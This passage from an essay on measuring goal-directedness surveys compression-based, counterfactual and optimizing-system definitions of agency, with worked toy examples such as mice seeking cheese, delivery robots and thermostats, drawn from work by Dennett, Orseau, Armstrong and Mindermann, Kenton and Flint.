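Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If the mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other does, and one may bluff by moving away from the cheese. The graphs that MacDermott and colleagues use can't contain loops, and the game-theoretic models that can handle such cases quickly become too large to compute. An observer could treat the second mouse's policy as a fixed part of the first one's surroundings, but would then miss how each mouse responds to changes in the other. This problem limits where the measure can be used, but doesn't show that its result for the single mouse is wrong.

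They conclude that measuring goal-directedness reveals only a relation between a system and the framework someone uses to model it. In their view, adopting Dennett's account means giving up on objective measurement. Dennett would have disagreed. In *True Believers*, he used the phrase "in the eye of the beholder" for the view he was trying to refute.

### What depends on the observer

Abel and colleagues make an argument that applies beyond this score. They start from a common definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that each of these conditions depends on a choice by the observer.

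Methods for finding the source of an action start from a list of causal variables, and a different list can give a different answer, even though a bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its movement and a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball doesn't. A fixed rule for responding to inputs counts as adaptive if any change in output is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° could have the goal of doing exactly that, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. An observer needs some further principle to dismiss these goals as meaningless.

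Abel and colleagues call each of these choices "arbitrary", which seems too strong. Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists have exact rules for converting velocities between frames, so people using different frames don't disagree about anything. Abel and colleagues offer no such rules, and they leave defining a frame precisely and proving their claim formally to future work. They also suggest that the intentional stance could provide a rule for choosing frames, by favouring whichever frame predicts or explains best. If that worked, the choice would no longer be arbitrary.

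Dennett wrote in 1971 that something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. In 1981 he added that adopting the stance is a free decision, but that its success or failure is a "perfectly objective" matter. Similarly, an observer can choose whether to score the mouse on cheese, but anyone who does so with the same options and utilities will get 0.19.

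In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman named Ella differently. Each predicts her well overall and treats the failures as noise, yet they may disagree about something as important as whether she will kill herself. Even if Brown is right about that, Jones may have been right about other things, and neither may be able to use the failures to improve their theory. Dennett thinks both patterns could be equally real, with no deeper fact to settle which one describes what Ella actually believes. He therefore intended the verdict to depend partly on the observer, but he also thought that an interpretation could be plainly wrong, and that astrology, unlike the intentional stance, fails to predict what people do.

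Writers disagree about what predictive success shows. McGregor and colleagues treat an intentional description as an optional perspective on a system, not an inherent property of it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of treating an AI system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one. To claim that a system behaves as if it maximizes expected utility, we need only McGregor and colleagues' more modest reading, because the claim isn't about the system's internal workings.

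Dependence on the observer probably causes the most trouble for simple systems. Dennett compares interpreting behaviour to breaking a code, an analogy he takes from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The longer a coded message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated solutions will both make sense of it. Dennett thought that radically different interpretations of a human being were possible in theory but negligible in practice. A system with only a few inputs and outputs is more like a short message, which several solutions may fit equally well.

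## Compression: is the goal a shorter description than the mechanism?

Compression criteria count a system as an expected utility maximizer only if its goal and beliefs, together with a procedure for maximizing, take less space to write down than a rule giving its output for every input. Dennett's comparison with code-breaking suggests this test. If the key to a code is as long as the message, then for any text of that length, some key will produce it, so a sensible result is no evidence that the key is right. Similarly, if a goal may take as long to state as the behaviour it explains, some goal will fit any behaviour, so the fit is no evidence that the system has that goal.

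### Counting the bits

The description length of something is the number of bits needed to specify it in a chosen language. Theorists usually measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the thing.

Suppose a delivery robot works in a town of 10,000 squares with irregular walls and can move in four directions. Picking one of four moves takes 2 bits, so a table with a move for every square takes 20,000 bits. If the robot always takes a shortest route to its charger, an observer with a map can instead name the charger's square, which takes 14 bits, and add a program that finds shortest routes and breaks ties. Even if that program takes 2,000 bits, this description is about a tenth as long as the table. If the robot wrongly believes that some square is blocked, naming that square takes another 14 bits, so each false belief the observer attributes makes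 the description longer.

A robot that always goes north can be described in a few bits, and no goal could shorten that description. The same applies to Dennett's lectern, because it is hard to find a goal that describes its behavior more briefly than the rule "stay put". The lectern could get the maximum score when the comparison was with random guessing, but here the goal has to give a shorter description than the best mechanical rule.

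Small systems are unlikely to pass this test. Specifying one of the food machine's 27 policies takes 4.8 bits, and specifying its favourite food takes 1.6. Describing the goal instead of the policy therefore saves at most 3.2 bits, and an optimizer written in any ordinary programming language is longer than that.

Shah's utility function doesn't give a shorter description than the policy itself, because it contains a copy of the whole policy and the observer still has to add a program that picks the rewarded action. Finding a shorter way to write the policy doesn't help, because it shortens both descriptions equally. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* also argues that building a utility function out of a pattern of behaviour only adds complexity. It defines "telos" as the difference between the complexity of an agent's behaviour and that of the simplest utility function that fits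 it. People may have little telos, since there may be no utility function much simpler than the collection of evolved habits that produces their choices.

Real systems also make mistakes, which a description has to record. An efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for an event to which it assigns probability p. A hypothesis that predicts behaviour well therefore gives a short record of it, and an observer can compare description lengths by comparing probabilities.

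### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made this comparison with Bayes's rule. They describe a system either as a device, which is a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which has a utility function and usually takes the best action for it. The observer doesn't know which device or which goal is the right one. Each hypothesis is therefore a mixture, a weighted average of the probabilities that all its members give to the observed actions. If the device mixture gives those actions a probability of M_d and the agent mixture gives them M_g, and the observer starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, then

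P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

In the theoretical version, a device with an ℓ-bit description gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a device with a long description has to predict much better than one with a short description to count for as much.

The experiments take place on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device remembers its last move and sees only what is directly in front of it, which is a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons. That makes 24 possible situations and hundreds of trillions of rules for choosing a move in each. The device mixture starts by giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 in every situation. After the system has made the same move all n times it has been in a situation, the mixture gives that move probability (n + 1)/(n + 4) the next time.

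The agent mixture has four goals, one for each balloon, with equal weights. An agent takes one of the best moves for its goal with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε, and the mixture averages over every ε from 0 to 1. Suppose the system makes 20 moves, each the only best move towards the same balloon. The sequence has a probability of 1/21 under that goal and less than one in a trillion under random guessing. If two of the 20 moves are mistakes, the probability under that goal falls to about one in 36,000.

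The results are negative log-likelihoods in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so the lower number marks the shorter description.

| What the system does | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
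| Heads for one balloon, then turns back for another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the system that goes straight to a balloon, the agent hypothesis is favored by 6.85 nats, or odds of more than 900 to 1. The system that wanders to the blue balloon also counts as an agent, because it would be very unlikely to reach that balloon by accident. For the system that runs in circles, the device hypothesis is favored by odds of more than 250 million to 1. Supposing that this system wants a balloon describes its 25 steps less well than random guessing, which would take 34.66 nats.

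For the random mover, both hypotheses do slightly worse than random guessing, which takes 138.63 nats, yet the posterior probability that the system is a device is 92 per cent. A verdict of "device" therefore partly means that the other hypothesis did no better, and it doesn't show that the device hypothesis predicts the system's behaviour well.

The result for the system that changes its mind depends heavily on which goals the observer allows. For this run, Orseau and colleagues let the agent switch goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. If the agent has to keep one goal throughout, the figure for the agent hypothesis rises from 30.30 to 92.14 and the device hypothesis is favored. The switching probability penalizes each change of goal. Without that penalty, an observer could change the goal at every step and again fit any behavior.

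The wall-follower is a less convincing case. Orseau and colleagues say that one might be tempted to describe it as wanting to avoid walls, but that it no longer seems like an agent once we have the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". That is plausible, but avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals, so the run shows only that the system isn't trying to reach a balloon. The agents are also given the whole map and a planner without penalty, while the devices see one square ahead. McGregor and colleagues contrast their work with attempts to separate agents from non-agents empirically, which must start from well-defined classes of each. The experimenters supplied those classes in the grid world.

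Orseau and colleagues also apply the idea informally to larger systems. Someone who thinks a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws explain more directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because describing its goal is about as simple as describing its mechanism. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short.

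A system can therefore pass the compression test without planning, which is fine if we claim only that it behaves as if it maximizes expected utility. But the short description predicts only that the network will make good moves. A player with unlimited computing power would often choose differently, and the observer has to record every difference. To know whether the goal compresses the network's play, we would have to count those bits too.

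### Short programs and simple goals

Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* uses compression to answer Shah's twitching robot. It compares two Python programs you could send someone to predict the robot. One just prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the movements that maximize a utility function satisfied only by the consequences of twitching. The second program is longer and predicts no better. On this reading, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it treats it as an expected utility maximizer.

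The essay distinguishes this from a second kind of efficiency, saving the observer time, as the intentional stance does with a chess computer. Shah replied that, as an argument about AI risk, this proves too much, because many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they needn't worry about it taking over the world. This is a good objection to the time-saving version, which depends on what the observer knows, but the shortest program for predicting a laptop doesn't depend on whether its owner understands computers.

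Another commenter objected that the test does little to help us decide whether a planned AI system would deceive people. To find out whether a goal predicts the system best, we would have to work out the system's behaviour and compare it with that of many possible maximizers. By then we could probably tell directly whether the system would deceive people.

In *Consequentialists*, Udell proposes weighting utility functions by simplicity, so that something is an agent to the extent that simple utility functions predict its behaviour. Udell thinks a rock fails this test because the only goal it could have is to perform "the steps in the dance of being an ordinary rock", which is a strange goal to have to specify. Almost any agent could use a hundred-dollar bill, but a rock does nothing with one placed on it, and anyone can take the bill back without a struggle.

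The rock fails the compression test because the mechanical rule "lie still" is at least as simple as the goal "lie still". Weighting goals by simplicity wouldn't exclude the rock by itself, since that goal is very simple. The hundred-dollar bill instead tests whether the system uses resources that would help with its supposed goal. An agent that badly wanted to lie still might spend the money on a fence. This is closer to the Pareto test, and it requires first deciding that money counts as a resource for rocks.

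### Worlds without a given boundary

In these proposals, somebody has already decided what the system's inputs and outputs are. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, does without this. The world is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells like Conway's Game of Life, and any finite pattern of cells is a candidate for having preferences. Oesterheld asks how probable it is that a pattern, s, has a utility function u over whole histories of the world:

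P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s).

P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximize u would choose to put the pattern s there. P(u) is higher for utility functions with shorter descriptions. Suppose entropy, a measure of disorder, increases wherever a creature goes. Entropy would also increase with almost anything else in its place, so an agent who wanted more entropy would have no special reason to choose the creature, and P(s | u) is low for that utility function. A contrived utility function that only this creature could satisfy makes P(s | u) high, but its long description makes P(u) low.

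Oesterheld intends meaningless patterns to get a high probability only for constant utility functions, which assign every history the same value. This roughly works for a patch of 100 cells randomly filled black or white. Under a constant utility function, every possible filling is equally likely, so the observed one has probability 2^(−100). A utility function maximized only by this filling makes it certain, but takes about 100 bits to state, which cancels the gain in probability.

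Oesterheld's formula would attribute to a blank patch a preference for being blank. The demand that all 100 cells be white might take only 20 bits to describe, and would then beat indifference by a factor of about 2^80. Orseau and colleagues avoid this problem because they also consider descriptions of the patch as a device, and a blank patch has a very short one. Oesterheld's formula does not include such descriptions. Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the calculation, which would matter a great deal because the paper's purpose is to add up the welfare of every pattern that ever exists. No computer could carry out the calculation, and P(s | u) requires an exact theory of rational choice, which philosophers still dispute.

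### A mechanism can contain an optimizer

Comparing goals and mechanisms has a deeper problem. The delivery robot's goal-based description consisted of a charger's location and a route-finding program. Together, these form a program that takes the robot's position and outputs a move. If any program can count as a device, the 2,000-bit description that seemed to favour the goal also describes a mechanism.

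Orseau and colleagues use the invariance theorem of algorithmic information theory to bound the length of an agent's description as a device. The theorem states that the shortest descriptions of an object in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant, because one can always add a program that translates between the languages. Similarly, a class containing all computable devices also contains an interpreter that turns any computable agent's goal into behaviour. The shortest description of an agent as a device is therefore at most as long as its agent description plus the interpreter.

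A fixed difference in description length can still be large. If the interpreter takes 2,000 bits and we count them only for devices, an agent could be favoured by odds of 2^2000 to 1. But its advantage can't exceed that, however long or clever its behaviour, so the maximum depends on the length of the interpreter, not on the system. If we also count the optimizer for agents, as we did when we described the robot, the advantage can disappear.

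The experiments avoid the problem by allowing only devices that react to the square in front of them. Another option is to penalize computing time. The speed prior does this by giving less weight to programs that take longer to run, so a device with a planner inside it is penalized for all its searching. Orseau and colleagues point out that this can favor agent descriptions too much. The agent description's planning time isn't counted, so an observer might reduce the penalty by redescribing every device as an agent with Shah's utility function.

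They suggest correcting for this by counting each bit of a goal twice, so that a utility function of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−2ℓ). Shah's function for a 100-bit rule would then count as about 200 bits, and a 10-bit goal as 20. A simple device would still be classified as a device unless the penalty for its running time exceeded about 100 bits. The correction seems reasonable, but they offer the factor of two only as an example, and the classification of a borderline system could depend on it.

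The choice of programming language also matters. Fernandez's essay notes that people who choose different languages will disagree about how agent-like a system is by at most an additive constant. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this constant can be arbitrarily large. For example, one could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for whichever description one prefers.

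Udell defends leaving the choice of language to good sense. Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that gives more weight to shorter programs, also needs a reasonable language. In a contrived enough language, the simplest hypothesis would predict that Canada is about to invade the United States, but the contrivance would be obvious to everyone else. This defence is fair when one description is thousands of bits shorter than the other, but when they differ by 10 bits, switching between two sensible languages could change which description is shorter.

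### Comparing equally successful policies

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) summarizes a definition of goal-directedness by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. For a given goal and set of beliefs, an observer finds the shortest policy that, under those beliefs, has at least as much expected utility as the system's own. The score for that goal and set of beliefs is the length of this shortest policy in bits, minus the number of bits needed to state the goal and beliefs. The system's overall score is the highest it can get for any goal and beliefs.

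With Shah's utility function, only the policy itself does well enough, and the function is about as long as the policy, so the score is about zero. With a constant utility function, even the shortest policy does well enough, so the score is at most zero. A machine's complexity doesn't raise its score if a simple rule would achieve the same result. For example, if a machine with a thousand gears only keeps a door shut, the policy to use in the comparison for that goal is a doorstop's.

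According to Xu and Rivera, AIXI gets an infinite score. AIXI is a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward while considering every computable environment it might be in. No computer program could achieve as much of this expected reward, so no finite policy matches it.

The embedded optimizer also limits the scores of more ordinary systems. Suppose the beliefs are that nothing exists but a game of chess. A program that examines every possible continuation would play perfectly and could be quite short, though it would take extremely long to choose a move. This program is one of the policies that serve the goal equally well, so even a perfect chess player can't score more than roughly the program's length. Taking computing time into account would help with this problem too, because exhaustive search would then count as a complex policy despite its short program.

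### Drawing goals at random

Kosoy's definition involves searching over every utility function, which nobody can do. Xu and Rivera propose a measure they can estimate. It compares two ways of generating a policy. The first is to draw one at random from all deterministic policies. The second is to draw a random reward function and then a policy that is optimal for it. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first. The logarithm of this ratio is the number of bits saved by describing the policy as the solution to a randomly chosen problem.

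For the food machine, the first method gives each of the 27 policies a probability of 1/27. If the random rewards depend only on the final food, the best policy always ends with the same food, so three policies have a probability of 1/3 each and the other 24 have a probability of 0. Each of the three gets a ratio of 9, which saves 3.2 bits, as before. But if every exchange has its own random reward, all 27 policies are equally likely to be optimal, and every ratio is 1.

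Xu and Rivera do give rewards to individual transitions, so their measure depends on what connects one choice to the next. In an MDP with many steps, a high reward on one transition affects the best action in many states. They also try a version that rewards only a few transitions, which makes the reward function shorter to describe.

Calculating the ratio exactly is too hard even in fairly small environments, so they trained a classifier to predict which method produced a policy. If both methods are equally common and the classifier assigns probability p to random rewards, the ratio is p/(1 − p). They tried this on 10,000 small MDPs, each with ten states and four actions, in which the system could always choose to stay where it was. The most predictive feature was how often a policy stayed put. Policies classified as goal-directed stayed put less often and passed through states with more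 exits.

The measure works less well in less structured environments. When Xu and Rivera made the transition probabilities random and drew 10,000 reward functions, no optimal policy came up more than three times. They conclude that the optimal policies were spread roughly evenly, which would leave nothing for a classifier to detect. But ten states and four actions allow more than a million deterministic policies, so 10,000 draws could miss a moderate unevenness.

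Xu and Rivera also trained classifiers on a simulated taxi that picks up and delivers passengers, with inconclusive results. In one test, they took policies trained for this task and, wherever a policy stayed put, changed the action with a probability of one half to one that moved the taxi. The classifier rated these altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals, which surprised them. It had probably learned to associate movement with goal-directedness, whether or not the movement served a goal.

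### Separating goals from irrationality

Most of these proposals infer an agent's goal under a fixed assumption about how well the agent pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann let both the goal and the assumption vary. They split a policy into a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns reward functions into policies and which includes a person's biases and mistakes. They assume that the observer knows the complete policy and the environment, and ask whether simplicity can identify the right split.

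Without a preference for simplicity, any reward function fits any policy, because some planner turns the one into the other. Adding the preference favours some absurd splits:

- a planner that ignores the reward function and always follows the observed policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with Shah's function as the reward;
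- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of Shah's function as the reward.

If a planner and a reward function fit a policy, running the planner on the reward function produces that policy. So no split can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The three absurd splits each add only a few lines to that description, so all three are close to the minimum length. This holds in any language that can express those lines briefly, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's standard for a reasonable language.

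Reversing both the goal and how the system pursues it also adds almost nothing to the length of the description. If someone seems to pursue pleasure fairly competently, an equally simple theory says that they want to suffer and are systematically bad at it. MacDermott and colleagues' measure has the same problem, since a mouse that always avoids cheese gets the same score as one that always finds it.

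The split that people would consider sensible is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify each bias exactly. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and even within one person over time, so a sensible split contains information that isn't in the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible split.

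They consider several repairs. Penalizing computing time doesn't help, because a planner can check whether the reward function merely encodes the policy and, if so, run the policy directly. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because one part of each absurd split is almost empty. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three absurd splits, but an observer could still divide the situations into two groups and use a different absurd split for each. They conclude that people who agree about each other's motives must share assumptions beyond simplicity, which they couldn't have learned from observation alone.

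The result is less of a problem for a test of expected utility maximization than for a method of inferring what someone really wants. A test can require a planner that maximizes, with some allowance for random mistakes, as Orseau and colleagues do. This rules out the planner that ignores rewards and the one that minimizes them, and penalizing the length of the goal removes any advantage of Shah's function. However, a consistent bias will then look like part of the goal. For example, a person who always overpays for chocolate after thinking of a large number will appear to enjoy overpaying.

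Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show that behaviour can leave an agent's goal undetermined. Alice has a full house that only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat, and Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet both explain the call. An observer who could read Alice's algorithm might see whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above one half or below it, and whether she bases the estimate on the cards or on Bob's manner. The observer would still have to be sure that the variable labelled as her chance of winning actually represented it.

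## Counterfactual robustness: does behaviour change when its consequences change?

An observer who can't read Alice's algorithm could instead change what calling achieves. Suppose the host announces, before she decides, that the pot will go to charity whoever wins. If Alice wants money, calling can now only lose her money, so she should fold. If she wants to please Bob by losing to him, she still has a reason to call. Both goals explain her call in the original game, but they predict different behaviour in the new one.

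### Three ways to change the situation

Asking what a system would do "if things were different" can mean at least three things. Suppose a delivery robot receives a radio message saying which of two chargers, A or B, is free, and then drives there. An experimenter can change the robot's input by sending a different message. They can disturb its state by picking it up halfway and putting it down in another street. They can also change what its actions bring about, by crossing the wires to its wheels so that the command for a left turn produces a right turn. Four robots that all reach charger A on an ordinary day could react differently:

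| How the robot works | The message names charger B | Someone moves it to another street | Left and right commands swap effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays back one recorded route to A | Goes to A | Gets lost | Gets lost |
| Plays back a recorded route to whichever charger is free | Goes to B | Gets lost | Gets lost |
| Looks up the best move for each street and charger | Goes to B | Arrives | Gets lost |
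| Learns what its commands do and plans a route | Goes to B | Arrives | Arrives after some mistakes |

Sending the robot a new message can refute the claim that it heads for whichever charger is free, and moving it can refute the claim that it is heading for a place rather than completing a series of turns. Crossing the wires can refute the claim that it chooses commands because of where they lead. The look-up robot's designer chose its moves because of where they lead, but the robot repeats them even when they lead somewhere else.

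These are different experiments, but a complete policy specifies what the robot does in all of them, including after it commands a left turn and sees itself turning right.

### Why the complete policy is not enough

In *Exactly which objection are you talking about here?*, Wentworth and Shah agreed that the triviality objection loses force once we know a system's full counterfactual behaviour. This appears to conflict with a theorem by McGregor and colleagues, which assumes that the observer has this knowledge and shows that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some environment and goal.

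The two positions are compatible because they hold different things fixed. McGregor and colleagues combine an environment and a condition for success into a package they call a teleo-environment, so when they vary the goal they also vary the environment. An observer can study the whole policy, including how the robot reacts to crossed wires, and then choose a package that rewards exactly those reactions. McGregor and colleagues also show that a policy that is optimal for one package is optimal at the next step for a new package, derived from the old one by a modified form of Bayesian updating. The observer therefore can't switch to an unrelated goal halfway through, but doesn't need to, having chosen the original package knowing everything the system would do.

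Changing the consequences can refute the claim only if the observer keeps the same utility function throughout. Suppose a mouse can press lever A, which normally delivers cheese, or lever B, which normally delivers nothing. Swapping the wiring reverses this, and the mouse has had time to learn which wiring it faces.

| Normal wiring | Swapped wiring | If utility depends only on cheese and stays the same | If utility may change with the wiring |
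|---|---|---|---|
| Presses A | Presses B | Wants cheese | Wants cheese both times |
| Presses B | Presses A | Wants to avoid cheese | Avoids cheese both times |
| Presses A | Presses A | Must be indifferent | Wants cheese, then avoids it |
| Presses B | Presses B | Must be indifferent | Avoids cheese, then wants it |

The observer could also explain the mouse that always presses A by saying that it likes lever A, or that it wants cheese but hasn't noticed the new wiring. To rule these explanations out, the observer has to decide beforehand that utility depends on cheese and not levers, and needs independent reason to think the mouse knows the wiring. The test then gets harder to pass by accident as the number of situations grows. With ten pairs of levers, there are 1,024 ways to press one lever from each pair, and only two of them, always getting the cheese and always avoiding it, fit a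 non-constant utility for cheese.

Shah didn't think the point about counterfactual behaviour changed the main conclusion that coherence arguments imply nothing about AI risk without further assumptions. Holding the utility fixed is one such assumption.

### Testing a mouse by intervention

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock can be the perfect size to stop the water in a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

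Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It decides to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it intended with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse decides to go right, it finds the cheese either by not slipping when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left, with a total probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

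| p (goes the way it intended) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese if it decides to go right | Chance if it decides to go left | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

A mouse that wants the cheese and knows p and q should reverse its decision if only one of them changes in this way, but not if both do.

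Kenton and colleagues distinguish ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position on a particular trial, from mechanisms, which specify how each variable depends on its causes. The mechanisms are p for the mouse's position, q for whether it gets the cheese, and the mouse's decision rule for its decision. Pushing the mouse to the left on one trial changes its position but gives it no chance to adapt. Making the ice more slippery on every trial changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn from earlier trials and adjust.

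Their algorithm takes each pair of variables, including mechanisms, and changes one while holding everything except the other fixed. If the other changes too, the algorithm draws an arrow from the first to the second. For the mouse, it draws arrows from both p and q to the decision rule.

The algorithm then checks what the mouse is trying to achieve. If the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to something else. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so there is no similar link to remove. Finally, the experimenter makes the mouse's decision irrelevant to where it ends up. If the mouse now ignores q too, it had been responding to q because of what its decision could achieve. The algorithm labels getting the cheese as the mouse's utility.

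This works even for a mouse with a single choice between two options, a system too small to pass a compression test. Kenton and colleagues also object that the test considers only what a system actually does, so it might count the rock in the pipe as an agent.

Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a proposal for making content recommendation safer. Engineers could reward a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, based on the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The aim is to give the system no incentive to change those opinions. But if the engineers trained the user model on past clicks, a change in how content affects people's opinions would change the predictions, and therefore what the system learns to recommend. Under the test, the system would then count as influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

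They prove that the algorithm gives the right answer under several assumptions, including that agents maximize expected utility in every situation the experimenter creates and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. If the assumptions fail, the algorithm may find decisions that aren't there. The method is therefore better suited to finding out what a maximizer cares about than to showing that something is one. It checks whether the decision rule changes, but not whether the new rule is the best one. A mouse that went left in the last row of the table would still be responding to both p and q, although no non-constant utility for cheese would fit all four of its decisions. To test for maximization, an observer also has to check whether the mouse could have made better decisions.

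The result also depends on which variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if the model leaves out the cheese, the algorithm will label the mouse's position as its utility. MacDermott and colleagues raise a deeper problem, that nothing in the method defines what makes a variable a mechanism. One can write the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent in only one of the two versions. For example, the location of the cheese could be something the mouse observes on each trial, or it could be part of the rule that determines what going right achieves. This is a serious problem for a method meant to discover agents automatically, but it matters less to an experimenter who starts with a particular goal in mind and says in advance which changes the mouse can learn about.

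### Learning, redesign and evolution

The verdict also depends on how long a system has to adapt and what does the adapting. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold, so Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat alone as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, the same way. Retraining in a changed environment would usually produce a different policy, so they count the training process as an agent. They generally don't count the finished policy as one, because it no longer changes.

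Behaviour can also adapt through natural selection. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down as the light changes during the day. The philosopher Larry Wright said that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, while the function of the behaviour is to keep their oxygen supply constant. The goal can be tested with artificial lights. Okasha thinks the real advantage is probably something else correlated with light, such as avoiding predators. If predators started hunting at a different depth, a plankton that responds only to light would keep following the light, though selection might change the behaviour over many generations. "Avoids predators" would then describe the evolving population better than the individual. The same question arises for bacteria that swim towards chemicals with no food value. It also arises for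 people. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares points out that they once behaved as though they wanted to maximize their genetic fitness, but then invented birth control.

Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. That seems to explain why thermostats are useful. But if a plumber would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe, the rock and the plumber together also pass the test, and almost any tool would pass in the same way. The observer has to decide beforehand whether the claim is about the tool alone or the tool and its maker together.

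### Systems that return to a target

Changing the consequences of a system's actions requires knowing what its actions are. In 2020, Alex Flint, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a definition of an optimizing system that avoids this requirement by considering the system and its surroundings together. An optimizing system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so if disturbed along the way.

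One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by starting with a guess, x, and repeatedly adjusting it to make (x² − 2)² smaller. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next few steps correct the error. Flint takes the basin to include every number the computer can represent, but with the example's step size of 0.001, the basin is much smaller. The program still finds the square root of 2 if the guess is changed to 15, but changing it to −1 makes the program settle on minus the square root of 2, and changing it to 100 makes the guesses grow without limit.

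A team building a house is a more robust optimizing system, because if someone removes a wall overnight, the builders replace it the next day. A satellite isn't an optimizing system with respect to its orbit, because if something pushes it into a new orbit, it stays there. A capped bottle of water isn't one either, although the cap keeps the water inside. The water starts in the bottle, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule moved outside wouldn't go back in.

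A ball in a bowl is the hard case because it satisfies the definition by rolling to the bottom from any starting point inside, and again after a push. *Defining optimization* calls such cases boring optimization, because most definitions include them but people are usually interested in surprising or impressive optimization. Flint accepts the ball as a weak optimizing system and compares it with a ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. A barrier would stop the ball alone, but the robot could lift the ball over the barrier.

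#### Nagel's conditions

Philosophers had worked on the same problem for decades. In *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, Kodaj credits the concept of plasticity to Richard Braithwaite in 1947. In Ernest Nagel's account, behaviour is plastic if the system can reach its goal by different paths or from different starting points, and persistent if the system adjusts when something threatens to keep it from the goal. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent because the kidneys remove more water when the level rises and the muscles release more when it falls.

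A marble in a bowl is plastic and persistent too. Nagel admitted that if such systems counted, nearly every process would be goal-directed and the concept would be superfluous. He therefore added a condition, which Okasha calls "somewhat obscure", that the variables governing the behaviour must be independent of one another. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, works through several readings of this condition and finds a problem with each:

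- If the system needs two independent variables of any kind, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because the band's length varies with the temperature.
- If it needs two independent forces that restore it to its goal, a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet qualifies, because both gravity and magnetism pull the bob back.
- If these forces must also be coordinated, the pendulum with the magnet fails, but so do the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the water in the blood.
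- If the disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring ones, most systems with real goals fail, because a working system keeps the two in balance.

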